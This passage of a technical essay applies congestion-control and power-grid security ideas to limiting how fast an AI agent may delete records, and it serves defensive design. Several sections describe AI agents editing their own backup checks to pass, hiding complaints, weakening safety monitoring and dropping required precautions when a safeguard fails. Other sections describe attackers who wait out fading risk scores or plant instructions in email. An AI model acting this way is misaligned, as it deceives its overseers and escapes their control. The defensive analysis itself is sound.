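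For the company with the obsolete records, a round trip is the time between a wrong deletion and a complaint, which is two hours on a weekday. If the company adjusted its agent's limit every ten minutes based on the number of complaints, it would make twelve adjustments before seeing the effect of the first. It should wait at least two hours after each increase on weekdays and eight hours at weekends.

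### Warnings before loss

Packet loss signals congestion late, because the queue has already overflowed. Chiu and Jain call this point the cliff. The knee comes well before the cliff, where extra traffic makes packets wait longer but hardly increases the amount that gets through. A sender that received a congestion signal near the knee could slow down before the router discarded anything.

*The Addition of Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) to IP* (Ramakrishnan, Floyd and Black, 2001) sets out a standard way for routers to warn senders of congestion without discarding packets. When a router's average queue grows too long, the router marks some packets and forwards them as usual. The receiver tells the sender about the mark, and the sender halves its window as if it had lost a packet. A router with a full queue still has to discard packets. The scheme also depends on receivers reporting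 the marks honestly.

A newer design, L4S, described by Briscoe, De Schepper and colleagues in *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service*, warns senders even earlier. Older routers average the queue over time to avoid reacting to brief bursts, but this delays the signal. L4S routers mark packets as soon as a queue starts to grow, and senders respond to these frequent marks with smaller cuts to their sending rate. In tests under heavy load, all but the slowest 1% of packets waited no more than about 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 30 under older methods. *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* (Livingood, 2026) draws on the first large-scale deployment of L4S, and RCR Wireless' *T‑Mobile enables L4S across its 5G-A network* reports that the US carrier has rolled it out nationwide.

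The company could similarly halve its agent's limit when 50 records are waiting for repair, before the total reaches the 100 that staff can restore. But a router can measure its whole queue, whereas staff can count only the errors that somebody has noticed. At 5,000 deletions an hour, the agent would have made about 100 more wrong deletions that nobody had noticed yet, so the company would already have about 150 errors to repair. An early warning would also have to estimate unnoticed errors from the agent's recent deletions.

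### Controlling how many agents run at once

Two systems from 2026 apply AIMD to AI agents. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it to share the memory of the graphics processors that run a language model. The processors cache intermediate results for each agent's accumulated text so that they don't have to process the text again at every step. When the cache is full, the server discards the entries of agents that are waiting for a tool, then has to recompute them when those agents resume. In one large run, this recomputation took 49% of the total time.

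Chen and colleagues treat a discarded cache entry like a lost packet. Their controller lets two more agents run whenever less than 20% of the cache is in use. It halves the number of running agents if more than 50% is in use and fewer than 20% of lookups find what they need. Otherwise, it leaves the number unchanged. With a batch of 256 on eight processors, the controller cut the time for a set of tasks from 1,480 seconds to 362. It also beat fixed limits of 30, 32, 64 and 128 agents in a test on two processors. A fixed limit works badly here because each agent needs more memory as it runs, so a number that is safe at the start can later be too high.

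The gain depended on good settings, though. When Chen and colleagues lowered the lower threshold from 20% to 10%, the eight-processor run took 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no controller. With the threshold at 50%, it took 2,763 seconds. A self-adjusting limit still relies on fixed numbers that someone has to choose well.

The other system, HiveMind, was built in response to a failure that Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues describe in *HIVEMIND* (2026). In April 2026 they ran 11 coding agents that shared one account with a model provider. Three crashed when their connections failed, each after using about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The provider had enough capacity for all 11, and Agyemang and colleagues believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes. HiveMind passes all the agents' requests through one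 program, which slowly raises the number of simultaneous requests it allows while replies are prompt, and halves it after an error or when replies slow down.

AIMD mattered little in a test with 11 simulated agents. One died when the researchers switched AIMD off, but seven died when they switched off automatic retries. Even the single death may have been chance, because two of the 11 died in another test of the same scenario with every feature on. If ten agents hit a limit and each retries on its own, their requests may arrive together and hit it again, much like the duplicate packets of 1986. HiveMind avoids this by making the agents take turns retrying. Nearly all these results come from a mock server. In trials with real models on local machines, one agent died in an early run when a server disconnected. Once the researchers had made HiveMind retry after that error too, no agents died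 with or without HiveMind.

CONCUR and HiveMind limit load but don't change what an agent is permitted to do. An agent that has waited its turn may still delete any record its credentials allow. Running five deletion agents instead of ten would halve the expected number of undiscovered errors, but these systems would make that change in response to short memory or slow replies, not a failed backup.

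### Two agents and one shared cap

Several controllers can also disrupt a system that each is trying to improve. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied this on a 5G test system with a simulated radio. The system followed O-RAN, a set of standards that lets a mobile operator run control programs from different suppliers on the same network. One agent was meant to keep delays short for a group of users, so it raised that group's quota of radio capacity whenever delays grew. The other was meant to save energy, so it lowered the cap on total capacity whenever some was idle. Lowering the cap lengthened the delays, which prompted the first agent to ask for more capacity. Neither agent had information about the other.

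The system had 51 blocks of capacity. Both agents acted every five seconds and moved their settings two blocks at a time, but it took about seven seconds for the effect of a change to show up in their data. Natanzi and Tang calculate that, if the agents react strongly enough to each other, the shared settings will keep swinging by at least

step size × ⌈delay / time between actions⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Seven divided by five rounds up to two, so the swing should be at least four blocks.

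Natanzi and Tang put the system through two surges in traffic and repeated the test five times. The cap moved again during the second surge in three of the five repetitions, by 2, 2 and 6 blocks. They conclude that the agents' interaction caused this, saying that the cap didn't move when either agent ran alone. But they never ran the energy agent alone, only the delay agent, which can't change the cap. Two of the three movements were also single steps, smaller than the predicted swing. The argument about delay is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence that the two agents were caught in a lasting oscillation.

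The harm to other users didn't depend on the agents interacting either, because one agent pursuing its own goal was enough to cause it. A second group of users fell short of its target speed 55% of the time with only the delay agent running, and 40% of the time with both agents running.

Natanzi and Tang's remedy is a gatekeeper that checks every proposed change. It refuses any that would make the quotas add up to more than the cap, that affects a setting already changed in the past eight seconds, or that is too small to matter. The eight-second wait is slightly longer than the delay, so an agent can see the result of one change before anyone changes that setting again. With the gatekeeper, the cap moved by an average of 0.4 blocks in the second surge instead of 2, and the second group fell short only 0.3% of the time. The check on the total accounted for 537 of the 548 refusals. The protected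 group missed its delay target 93% of the time instead of 85%, though it did so more than 80% of the time in every version of the test.

### Sharing a buffer among many agents

If the company runs more than one agent, it needs a check on their combined deletions. Suppose ten agents delete obsolete records on a healthy weekday. Each correctly reads that staff can restore 100 records, so each keeps to its limit of 5,000 deletions an hour. Together they make 50,000 deletions an hour and have about 1,000 undiscovered errors at any moment, ten times what staff can restore.

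The simplest solution is to divide the capacity in advance, so that each agent may make 500 deletions an hour. HiveMind does this with tokens. It gives each agent a fixed share of a common pool, warns the agent at 85% of that share, and stops it at 100%. Fixed shares are easy to enforce, but an idle agent's share goes to waste.

Separate limits for each agent also require more caution. If errors are independent, ten agents sharing a pool could make about 3,950 deletions an hour between them with a 1% chance of wrongly deleting more than the 100 records staff can restore. If each agent had its own limit of ten wrongly deleted records, and the same 1% chance of exceeding it, each could make only about 240 deletions an hour, or 2,400 in all, because a small share needs a proportionally larger margin.

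However, ten copies of the same agent are likely to make the same mistakes, so it is again safer to treat every recent deletion as possibly wrong. To do that for several agents at once, the company could apply conservation of packets by keeping a shared ledger with 100 places. An agent would reserve a place before each deletion, and the place would become free two hours later if nobody had complained. If somebody complained, the place would stay taken until staff had restored the record. When all 100 places were taken, every agent would have to wait. The ten agents together would then average at most 50 deletions an hour, the same limit as for one agent that might be wrong every time.

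Checking for a free place and taking it must be a single step, or two agents could both take the last one. The ledger also has to be at a point that every deletion passes through. Jacobson and Karels make the same point about networks, where senders can avoid overloading a link but only the routers have enough information to share it fairly.

A ledger for deletions may still leave out other work that the same staff must do. Suppose two administrators can either restore 100 records or correct 60 refunds in the time available. If the company kept separate ledgers for its deletion and refund agents, it would be counting on the administrators to do both. It should reserve staff hours as well as space in the backup.

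The ledger is less reliable than congestion control because the company would treat two hours of silence as a sign that a deletion was correct. An internet sender treats silence as a sign of loss and waits for the receiver to confirm that a packet has arrived. A customer who pays once a year may not notice a wrong deletion for months, so some places would become free too early. Having staff check a sample of deletions before releasing their places would give the company some positive confirmation.

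### Finding a limit by exceeding it

AIMD finds the limit by repeatedly exceeding it. On the internet this does little harm, because the sender keeps a copy of each packet until the receiver acknowledges it, so a lost packet usually causes only a short delay. Even there, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the method appropriate only for data that can tolerate delays and losses. The method can spoil a voice or video call.

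An agent's environment may have no such copy. If the company raised its agent's limit until a record was lost, it would permanently lose a customer's history to find the limit. The two senders in the example exceed their limit about every 15 rounds, so an agent that followed the same pattern and adjusted its limit once a day would lose more records about every two weeks. If the agent could disclose medical files, even the first overshoot would be unacceptable, and no queue would build up beforehand to give an early warning.

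The absence of trouble is also poor evidence that an environment can absorb errors. An overloaded router soon discards packets, so a sender that loses none can infer that the network has room. But a failed backup causes no trouble until someone needs it. If GitLab had used AIMD to set an agent's limit, the limit could have kept rising while the backup program was failing, until someone deleted the main database.

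The company can still lower the limit quickly and raise it slowly, as AIMD does, without adopting AIMD's probing. When a check finds that the backups have failed, the weekday limit should drop at once from 5,000 deletions an hour to 500. After the backups return, the limit could rise by 500 for each day on which a trial restoration succeeds, reaching 5,000 again after nine successful days. It would not rise above 5,000, however many trials succeeded.

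Probing is safe where the company can make overshooting the limit harmless. To find out how many records staff can restore in a day, it could run drills in which it deletes the records of invented customers, starting with 20 and adding 20 each time, until the staff can't finish within the day. Overshooting would then lead to only a few hours of overtime, and the company could set its agents' limit below the number at which the staff fell behind.

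## Attacks on the readings that set the limit

On a weekday, the company's agent may delete 5,000 customer records an hour if the backups are healthy and 500 if they have failed. An attacker can get the agent the higher limit by making failed backups look healthy, without breaking into the program that enforces the limit. A fixed limit of 125 an hour can't be raised this way because it doesn't depend on the state of the backups. With either kind of limit, the company has to protect the stored numbers and the program that enforces them.

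A condition-based limit also depends on the backup program, the monitor that checks it, the network between them, the staff calendar and the calculation itself. If someone changed the agent's estimated error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the formula would raise the healthy weekday limit to 50,000, even if every backup reading were accurate. Once a status page sets an agent's authority, it is part of the company's security, and errors in it are more than a nuisance for administrators.

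### False readings that agree with each other

Grid operators can't measure everything they need to know, so software estimates the state of the grid from its meters. There are more meters than unknown quantities, and a broken meter usually contradicts the others. The software finds the state that best fits the readings, calculates what each meter should have shown, and accepts the readings if

‖z − H·x̂‖ ≤ τ

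Here z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state, H converts a state into the readings it would produce, and τ is the largest mismatch the software tolerates.

Suppose two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts, and a third meter shows the total of 100. If the first meter breaks and shows 70, the readings no longer add up. But if an attacker changes the first reading to 70 and the second to 30, the readings still add up even though two of them are false.

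Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this weakness is general. If false readings shift the estimated state by c, and they differ from the true readings by exactly H·c, the mismatch is

(z + H·c) − H·(x̂ + c) = z − H·x̂

This is the same mismatch as before, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have, however large the error. The check can show only that the readings fit each other and the model of the grid.

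On a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually give one chosen quantity a false value by falsifying ten of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to find out, and be able to alter the meters or their readings. They also used a simplified, linear model of power flow, but later researchers extended the attack to more realistic models.

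The company could run a similar check by comparing the backup program's report with the size of the backup file and the log entry. This would catch an accidental failure such as GitLab's empty folder. But if all three come from one server, an attacker who controls that server can make them match.

### From a false reading to an overloaded line

A false reading does damage only when a person or program acts on it. *A Detection Mechanism Against Load-Redistribution Attacks in Smart Grids* (2019) gives a small example in which two areas each use 100 megawatts. False readings show 105 and 95, so the total still looks right. The software that assigns output to power plants responds to the false readings, and one line then carries 34 megawatts, 13.3% over its limit. If the readings are wrong by 10% instead of 5%, the overload doubles, but operators are more likely to notice.

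Whether such an attack works depends heavily on how much spare capacity the grid has. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated a small grid and let the attacker falsify any meter. No attack overloaded its target at the normal line ratings, but some did when they halved the ratings to represent a congested grid.

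Unused capacity absorbs the effects of false readings, so it shouldn't be counted simply as waste, as it is in the argument for varying limits. If a monitor reports failed backups as healthy, the company would normally lose no records at a fixed limit of 125 deletions an hour, but about 90 if the limit had been raised to 5,000 an hour.

Real grids also follow the N-1 criterion, which requires enough margin to withstand the loss of any one component. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, tested a simulated grid of this kind that had 2,000 connection points and was laid out to resemble Texas. They targeted 25 cases in which the loss of one component would bring another close to its emergency limit. In eight of them, false readings led the operators' software to choose a pattern of generation that would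 overload the second component if the first were lost. The overloads exceeded the limit by at most about a tenth, and the operators' own checks showed none of them.

The same researchers found no practical way to overload a line while all the equipment was working. False changes of up to 90% in local demand weren't enough to overload even the most heavily loaded line. At 100%, their calculation predicted a slight overload, but the false readings also produced 3,197 warnings and 24,773 apparent violations, which no control-room operator would miss.

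A follow-up by Chu and colleagues, *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks…* (2020), concludes that an attacker would have to control a large share of the measurements and also physically cause the outage. Only an extremely sophisticated attacker could conceivably do both. All of this evidence comes from simulations, but it suggests that a margin kept for accidental failures also protects against false readings.

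The company could keep a margin of this kind by setting the agent's limit to what staff could restore after losing the better of two independent backups. Falsifying the status of one backup would then do no harm unless the attacker also destroyed or disabled the other.

### What a dynamic rating adds

A dynamic line rating, unlike a static one, depends on live data, which somebody has to collect, send and turn into a limit. Gentle and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory examined how this affects security, and each addition they describe has an equivalent at the company.

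| What a dynamic rating may add | Why it is hard to protect | The company's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the line | They are outside the substation's fence, and another firm may own or manage them | A storage supplier's report that a copy exists |
| Cellular or public internet links | The utility doesn't own the network | The connection between the supplier and the monitor |
| A calculation engine, sometimes run by a third party in the cloud | The utility may be unable to manage access, collect security logs or control the building | An outside service that calculates the agent's limit |

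Mandatory US security rules may not cover all of this equipment. The rules depend on how a device could affect the grid's reliability, and Gentle and colleagues think that sensors that only measure would probably fall outside the main category. But if a line's limit is based on a sensor's readings, a false reading can change how much power operators send down the line. The company could make the same mistake if it exempted its backup monitor from a security review because the monitor can't delete anything.

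If a calculation engine falls under the rules, the laboratory advises the utility to keep it on the utility's own premises, although the vendor may still operate it. The utility remains responsible for compliance even when a third party owns the engine. Keeping the engine on site means giving up some of the convenience of a cloud service and paying for machines and staff.

These are design weaknesses, and the laboratory's analysis reports no actual attack on a dynamic rating. But *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (Basumallik, 2020) lists access to the devices that monitor dynamic line limits among the usual assumptions behind successful attacks.

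Dynamic ratings can also help defend a grid. *Dynamic-Line-Rating-Based Robust Corrective Dispatch Against Load Redistribution Attacks With Unknown Objectives* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the extra capacity to find a pattern of generation that stays safe under any false shift in demand up to a chosen size, so operators don't have to detect the attack first. However, if the dynamic rating is higher than the line's true capacity, the line could sag into a tree without setting off an overload alarm. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose a rating between the static and dynamic values, giving up some capacity for a margin of safety.

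The company could compromise in the same way by allowing 1,000 deletions an hour on weekdays when the backups appeared healthy. The agent would work at a fifth of the speed. If that reading were false, there would be about 20 undiscovered errors and the company could restore only 10 of them, so it would lose about 10 records instead of 90.

### Dishonest feedback on the internet

In congestion control, the receiving computer reports on the network, and its operator may gain from a false report. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that a receiver could make a standard sender transmit at whatever speed the receiver's operator chose. For example, the receiver could acknowledge packets that hadn't arrived, hiding the losses that would otherwise slow the sender down. Its operator might do this to get a faster download or to flood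 the network. The weakness was in the official rules for senders, so even a program that followed them was vulnerable.

Savage and colleagues also designed a version of the protocol that doesn't rely on the receiver's honesty. In this version, a receiver that misbehaves can only slow down its own transfer.

The internet never adopted it. *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers* (Navarre and Bonaventure, 2025) tested 16 servers for QUIC, a newer protocol that is gradually replacing the old one, and found 11 vulnerable to false acknowledgements. Some sent data more than 200 times faster than they should have. QUIC encrypts nearly everything, but this didn't stop the attack, because the false acknowledgements came from a legitimate party to the connection. The encryption also prevented firewalls from detecting the attack.

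A QUIC server can detect this attack by occasionally skipping a packet number. Only a receiver that is guessing would acknowledge a skipped number, and when it eventually does, the server closes the connection. The QUIC standard describes both the attack and this defence, but makes the defence optional.

The defence makes acknowledgements longer because it leaves gaps in the packet numbering. When Navarre and Bonaventure added it to one server, it skipped at most one number in every 131,072 packets and took 17 seconds to end an attack. More frequent gaps would have ended the attack sooner. Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) describes a version that adjusts the gaps to the amount of data the sender may have in transit, since the check matters most at high speeds. Cloudflare, which maintains one of the vulnerable programs, found no evidence that anyone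 had exploited the flaw.

The company with the obsolete records should likewise check its backups more thoroughly before allowing 5,000 deletions an hour than before allowing 500.

### Readings about an agent's surroundings

A tool's label is another report from someone who may gain by lying. The read-only labels that Waghmare and Sufi found on irreversible tools may be honest mistakes, but a malicious toolmaker could mislabel a tool on purpose so that an agent would run it without approval. The company can safely let a "destructive" label tighten the agent's limits, but it shouldn't let a "read-only" label loosen them until someone has examined the tool. Someone also has to re-examine the tool whenever the toolmaker changes it.

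The agent itself may be able to change the readings. Suppose it is told to clear 30,000 records by Friday, but its limit is 500 an hour because the backup check keeps failing. If its credentials let it edit the check, it might, without any hostile aim, treat the failure as a fault to fix and change the check until it passes. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

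An agent can also influence a reading without touching the monitor. The shared ledger would hold a place for each recent deletion and free it after two hours without a complaint. If the same agent sorts the company's incoming mail and files some complaints as spam, the places would become free even though the records are still missing. The monitor would accurately report that no complaints had reached the staff. An attacker could produce the same result by planting instructions in an email that the agent reads.

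### Defences and their costs

**Restore tests.** Anyone who controls the backup program can forge a status flag, but they would find it much harder to produce a record's contents without a copy. The company could ask the backup for records that the agent deleted that morning. The live table no longer holds them, so the backup program can't get the answers there. Before each deletion, the company would store a fingerprint of the record (a short code that changes if the record changes) to check the answer against.

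If the backup lacks one in ten of these records, 44 random requests have a 99% chance of finding at least one gap. If it lacks one in a hundred, a 99% chance takes 459 requests. At the lower limit of 500 deletions an hour, the agent needs about 55 minutes to delete that many records, so the company would lose most of an hour of fast work each morning, which costs about $80 at a net gain of 2 cents per deletion. The test also puts some obsolete records at risk, and a sample can miss a small number of records that an attacker has removed.

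**Independent sensors.** A second monitor helps if it gets its information by another route and no single password or server gives access to both. If each monitor misses one backup failure in ten, and they fail independently, both miss only one in a hundred. An attacker who controls both can still make their false readings agree, as with the grid's meters. Protecting every source is rarely affordable, and Zhou and colleagues think securing all of a grid's critical equipment is unrealistic. Chu and colleagues suggest that operators identify the most vulnerable lines, then encrypt the measurements around them or lower those lines' limits.

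Two monitors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a failure on one day in 50, and the company uses the lower limit whenever either does so, the agent will slow down unnecessarily on about one day in 25. Each such day costs about $720 in lost work, but a false "healthy" reading could cost $45,000, so the company should use the lower limit when its monitors disagree. The calculation is different for an agent that can't safely stop, such as a trading agent that needs to sell what it holds, because an attacker could do harm just by setting off the alarm.

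A forecast can sometimes serve as an extra sensor. *Enhanced Dynamic Line Rating Forecasting under Cyber-Attacks via Incremental Learning Frameworks* (Moradzadeh, Mouhammadpourfard and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that accurately predicted the rating of a line in Iran in scenarios with and without cyberattacks. Weather follows patterns that software can learn, whereas a month of good backups gives much less information about whether last night's backup worked.

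**Signed evidence.** A digital signature shows which program produced a report and that nobody has altered it since. It would stop an attacker on the network from replacing "failed" with "healthy". It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the backup program or the program was wrong, because the signature on a false report would still be valid. Similarly, encryption didn't protect QUIC's servers when a legitimate receiver sent false acknowledgements. Signatures also require someone to issue, protect and replace the keys. If a key expires before it is replaced, the monitor has to reject genuine reports, and the agent's limit falls unnecessarily.

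**The agent should not have write access to the readings that set its limit.** The monitor, the staff calendar, the estimated error rate and the program that calculates the limit should be kept under a separate account, on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. The agent then can't repair a broken backup, even if it knows how, so its limit stays low until an administrator does. The company must also pay for a person or another agent to sort complaints.

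Even then, the agent's work will affect some readings, such as the number of records awaiting repair. The company can adopt the aim of Savage and colleagues and let anything the agent reports about itself tighten its limit but never loosen it. If the agent says that it has deleted the wrong record, the limit should fall. If it says that it has restored the record, the limit should stay where it is until someone else has checked. The drawback is that an agent that admits a mistake gets less work done. If the company then judges its agents by how many records they clear, it will favour the ones that report the fewest mistakes, whether or not they make fewer.

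## Attacks that use timing, memory and recovery

Accurate readings don't protect a company from an attacker who can wait for the right conditions or create them. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction in an email that will make the deletion agent misjudge every record it reads, and can choose the day the agent acts on it. On a weekend when the backups have failed, the agent will make about 1,000 wrong deletions before anyone notices. On a weekday with working backups, it will make 10,000, because the company's rule then lets it work forty times as fast.

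Treating every recent deletion as possibly wrong would make an attacker's choice of day matter much less, but it would limit the agent to 50 deletions an hour. A company that wants a faster agent has to consider what an attacker could gain by timing an attack well.

### Waiting for a risk score to fade

A system can tighten an agent's limits after suspicious behaviour by keeping a risk score, which rises with evidence of an attack and fades while nothing happens. Because the score fades, a single false alarm doesn't restrict the agent forever. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that an attacker can also exploit this fading by waiting a fixed time.

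They study agents that run in a loop. From one goal, the agent repeatedly finds work, carries it out, checks the result and saves what it has learned. Most safeguards start afresh with each task, which favours an attacker who keeps trying. If a safeguard stopped 95% of attacks and its failures were independent, the attacker would have a better than even chance of success within 14 rounds. (The failures often aren't independent, because a fixed filter blocks the same message every time.)

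Carrying a fading score from round to round looks like an obvious repair. In each round, the score becomes the larger of two numbers: the strength of any new evidence, and the old score multiplied by a fraction γ. Suppose the score starts at 0.9, γ is 0.8, and the system blocks risky actions while the score is at least 0.3. If the attacker does nothing, the score falls to 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37 and then 0.29, so the system allows risky actions again after five rounds. In general, the wait is

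⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

rounds, where ρ is the starting score, θ is the threshold, and the brackets mean rounding down. The length of time the agent will run doesn't appear in the formula. Slower fading helps only a little. With γ at 0.95, the attacker has to wait 22 rounds, which is less than a day if the agent completes a round every hour, and the agent may run for a year.

The remedy is a latch that stops the score from fading once the system records that someone has broken one of its rules, for example by resubmitting rejected work or tampering with the agent's memory. Wu, Jia and colleagues tested this with a starting score of 0.8, a γ of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, for which the formula gives a wait of two rounds. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after different waits, with 200 attacks in each case.

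| Quiet rounds before the attack | Score not carried over | Fading score | Latched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

A high score alone doesn't set the latch, and neither does an important action or an undecided reviewer. If they did, one large but legitimate job could restrict the agent permanently. But an attacker who arouses suspicion without breaking a written rule can still wait for the score to fade.

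The company with the obsolete records could make a similar mistake. If a disk failed, it is sensible to restore the agent's full limit after nine days of successful backup trials. But if an intruder tampered with the backups, those trials would show that the backups work but not that the intruder has gone, so the lower limit should stay until someone has found out how the intruder got in.

### A bound on the total damage

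The latch only limits how often a waiting attacker gets another chance. To limit the damage, Wu, Jia and colleagues add a budget for suspect actions and a checker that can halt the agent. They prove that the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is then at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ

Here B is the number of suspect actions at which the system halts the agent, and m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round. The checker is another language model, and δ is the minimum probability that it catches a round containing an unauthorized action the written rules missed.

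The term B + m − 1 covers actions that the written rules identify as unauthorized. The system counts these actions. The count is at most B − 1 at the last check before the halt, and the agent can take at most m more actions before the next check. The term m/δ covers actions that the rules allow but the operator never wanted. If the checker catches each round of such actions with probability δ, there will be 1/δ of these rounds on average, including the one it catches, with up to m actions in each.

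With B = 10, m = 5 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 10 + 5 − 1 + 10, or 24 actions, however many rounds the agent runs. If δ is 0.05, the bound is 114. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of δ, and nobody can measure how well a checker will do against attacks that nobody has thought of. In a test with 18 variants of an attack, the system countered at least 51% of the attempts in each, but Wu, Jia and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct estimate of δ. The term B + m − 1 is more dependable because it holds even if the attacker controls the checker, provided that every irreversible action passes through the point where the system counts it and nothing can lower the count.

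In simulated tasks, 0.1% of 1,000 attacks succeeded against the complete system, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against five weaker arrangements, one of which had no defence. The complete system still completed 96.9% of the target tasks in runs without an attack. However, Wu, Jia and colleagues designed each of the five kinds of attack to test one part of their system, so the weaker arrangements mostly lacked the check that would have stopped it. They also tested attacks that left visible traces within a task. These succeeded 6.2% of the time against an ordinary safeguard and never against the complete system. That smaller improvement is probably a better guide to how much the system would help against attacks that weren't designed with it in mind.

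### Breaking the safeguard

An attacker who can't reach the company's monitor may still be able to reach the company's backups. If the attacker destroyed them while the agent was making 5,000 deletions an hour, the company would lose about 90 customers' records, even if the agent stopped at once. An accidental storage failure could cause the same loss, but an attacker can choose when to destroy the backups. A second backup that the attacker can't reach would prevent most of the loss.

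Disabling a safeguard can also change what the agent does. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a required precaution, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. They then made the service that provided the precaution fail. A real attacker might cause this failure without breaking into anything, for example by using up a quota that the scanning service shares with other programs. The attacker gives the agent no instructions and relies on it to find another way to finish the task.

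Some agents did so without the precaution, dropping it after a failure in 41 of 249 runs where the fault targeted the protective service and in 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Random faults hit the protective service less often, which explains part of the difference. In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so someone checking only the results would have missed the problem.

However, the attack wasn't the main reason agents worked unprotected. Counting every cause, they did so in 84 of 251 fault-free runs (33.5%) and in 49.4% of targeted runs. The models differed greatly. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini ignored the precaution from the start in 25 of its 36, though it never dropped one after a failure. Five of the seven models belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

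Telling the agent that a check had failed didn't reliably help. In further tests, agents went ahead in 68 runs after a verification tool showed authentic evidence that the protection was missing. One model dropped its protections in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 after three.

Ma and colleagues therefore attached the requirement to the effect instead of the agent's plan. Whatever route the agent takes, a gate checks the condition just before the file changes or the upload leaves. It checks the actual state of the system, so a copy made after the file has changed doesn't count as a backup. In 864 further runs, there were 97 losses of protection, none of them in the 576 runs with the gate. This is expected when every action has to pass through the gate. The tests don't cover the harder task of finding every route in a real company's systems and putting it behind the gate.

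With the gate in place, agents also left some tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only refused unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if the refusal also listed the permitted alternatives that would satisfy the requirement. With the added information, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The same alternative tools were available in both cases, so a refusal should include what would make the action acceptable.

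For the company's agent, the gate would belong in the database. A delete command would fail unless a saved copy of that exact record already existed. An attacker who disabled the copying service could then stop the deletions but couldn't make them unsafe.

### Forcing the limit down

The attacker may only want to stop the deletions. Any limit that tightens in bad conditions lets an attacker halt useful work by making conditions worse.

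Wu, Jia and colleagues tested their own system against an attacker who wanted only to set off the latch. The agents completed all their tasks in 90.7% to 100% of runs without the latch, depending on which other safeguards were in place, and in none of the runs with it. The system had no secure way to release the latch, and in these runs it never recorded a forced halt, which would have called in an operator. The agent would therefore have remained restricted until somebody noticed.

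Congestion control has had a version of this problem for over 20 years. Internet senders slow down when they lose packets, and *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (Kuzmanovic and Knightly) showed how to exploit this with little traffic. The attacker sends a short burst that fills a router's queue, so many senders lose packets and slow down together. As they begin to recover, the attacker sends another burst. A 40-millisecond burst once a second takes up only 4% of the time, so the average traffic looks harmless. Kuzmanovic (2004) reports that the attack can hold senders to a small fraction of their normal speed, and that limited trials worked on parts of the internet.

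Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta, in *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*, describe the general form, which they call a reduction-of-quality (RoQ) attack. Unlike a conventional flood, which uses up a system's capacity, this attack uses only a small part of it and does its damage while the system is adjusting. In *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*, Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues extend the idea to admission control, which decides how many requests a server will accept. Admission control closely resembles a condition-based limit, because the server accepts fewer requests when it measures a heavier load.

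A limit that falls quickly and rises slowly is especially vulnerable to attack. Suppose an attacker overloads the company's backup server for one morning. The limit drops from 5,000 deletions an hour to 500, then rises by 500 after each successful working day, so it takes nine such days to recover. Assuming eight hours a day, the agent makes 180,000 fewer deletions than it would have at the full limit. At a net gain of 2 cents per deletion, the company loses $3,600, five times what it would lose from a single day at 500 an hour. If the attacker repeats this every ninth working day, the limit never gets back to 5,000 and averages 2,500.

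An attacker can also exploit a system that adds capacity automatically. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) describes attacks on cloud services that add computing power as demand rises. The attacker creates demand, the service keeps working normally, and its owner gets the bill. The company would face the same risk if it hired temporary staff whenever the repair queue grew, since anyone able to submit false complaints could make it pay for more staff.

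A floor on the agent's limit helps when an attacker tries to force the company to tighten it. The company's weekday limit of 500 already assumes that the backups have failed, so an attack on the backups gives the company no reason to lower it. If the company accumulates only 500 obsolete records a day, the agent can still clear them in an hour, and the attacker gains almost nothing. An attacker who also kept the repair staff busy could push the safe limit below 500, so the floor has to allow for staff shortages too. For harms that nobody can repair, the safe floor is zero, and the agent has to stop.

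Restrictions on the agent's permissions should also be narrow. A failed backup is a reason to restrict deletions, but not to stop the agent from answering customers' questions. Someone should investigate repeated short failures, even if each one resolves itself, because an attacker may be causing them.

Deciding how a latch should release is harder. Wu, Jia and colleagues conclude that release should require an explicit, authenticated clearance for a particular kind of action, not just the passage of time. They also warn that a system that halts and calls for help causes an outage if nobody answers. The company would therefore need someone on duty who could investigate and lift the restriction. An attacker who triggered the latch every day might wear that person down until they cleared it without investigating, so a second person should approve any clearance that follows a recent one.

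### Repeating a payment by restoring a checkpoint

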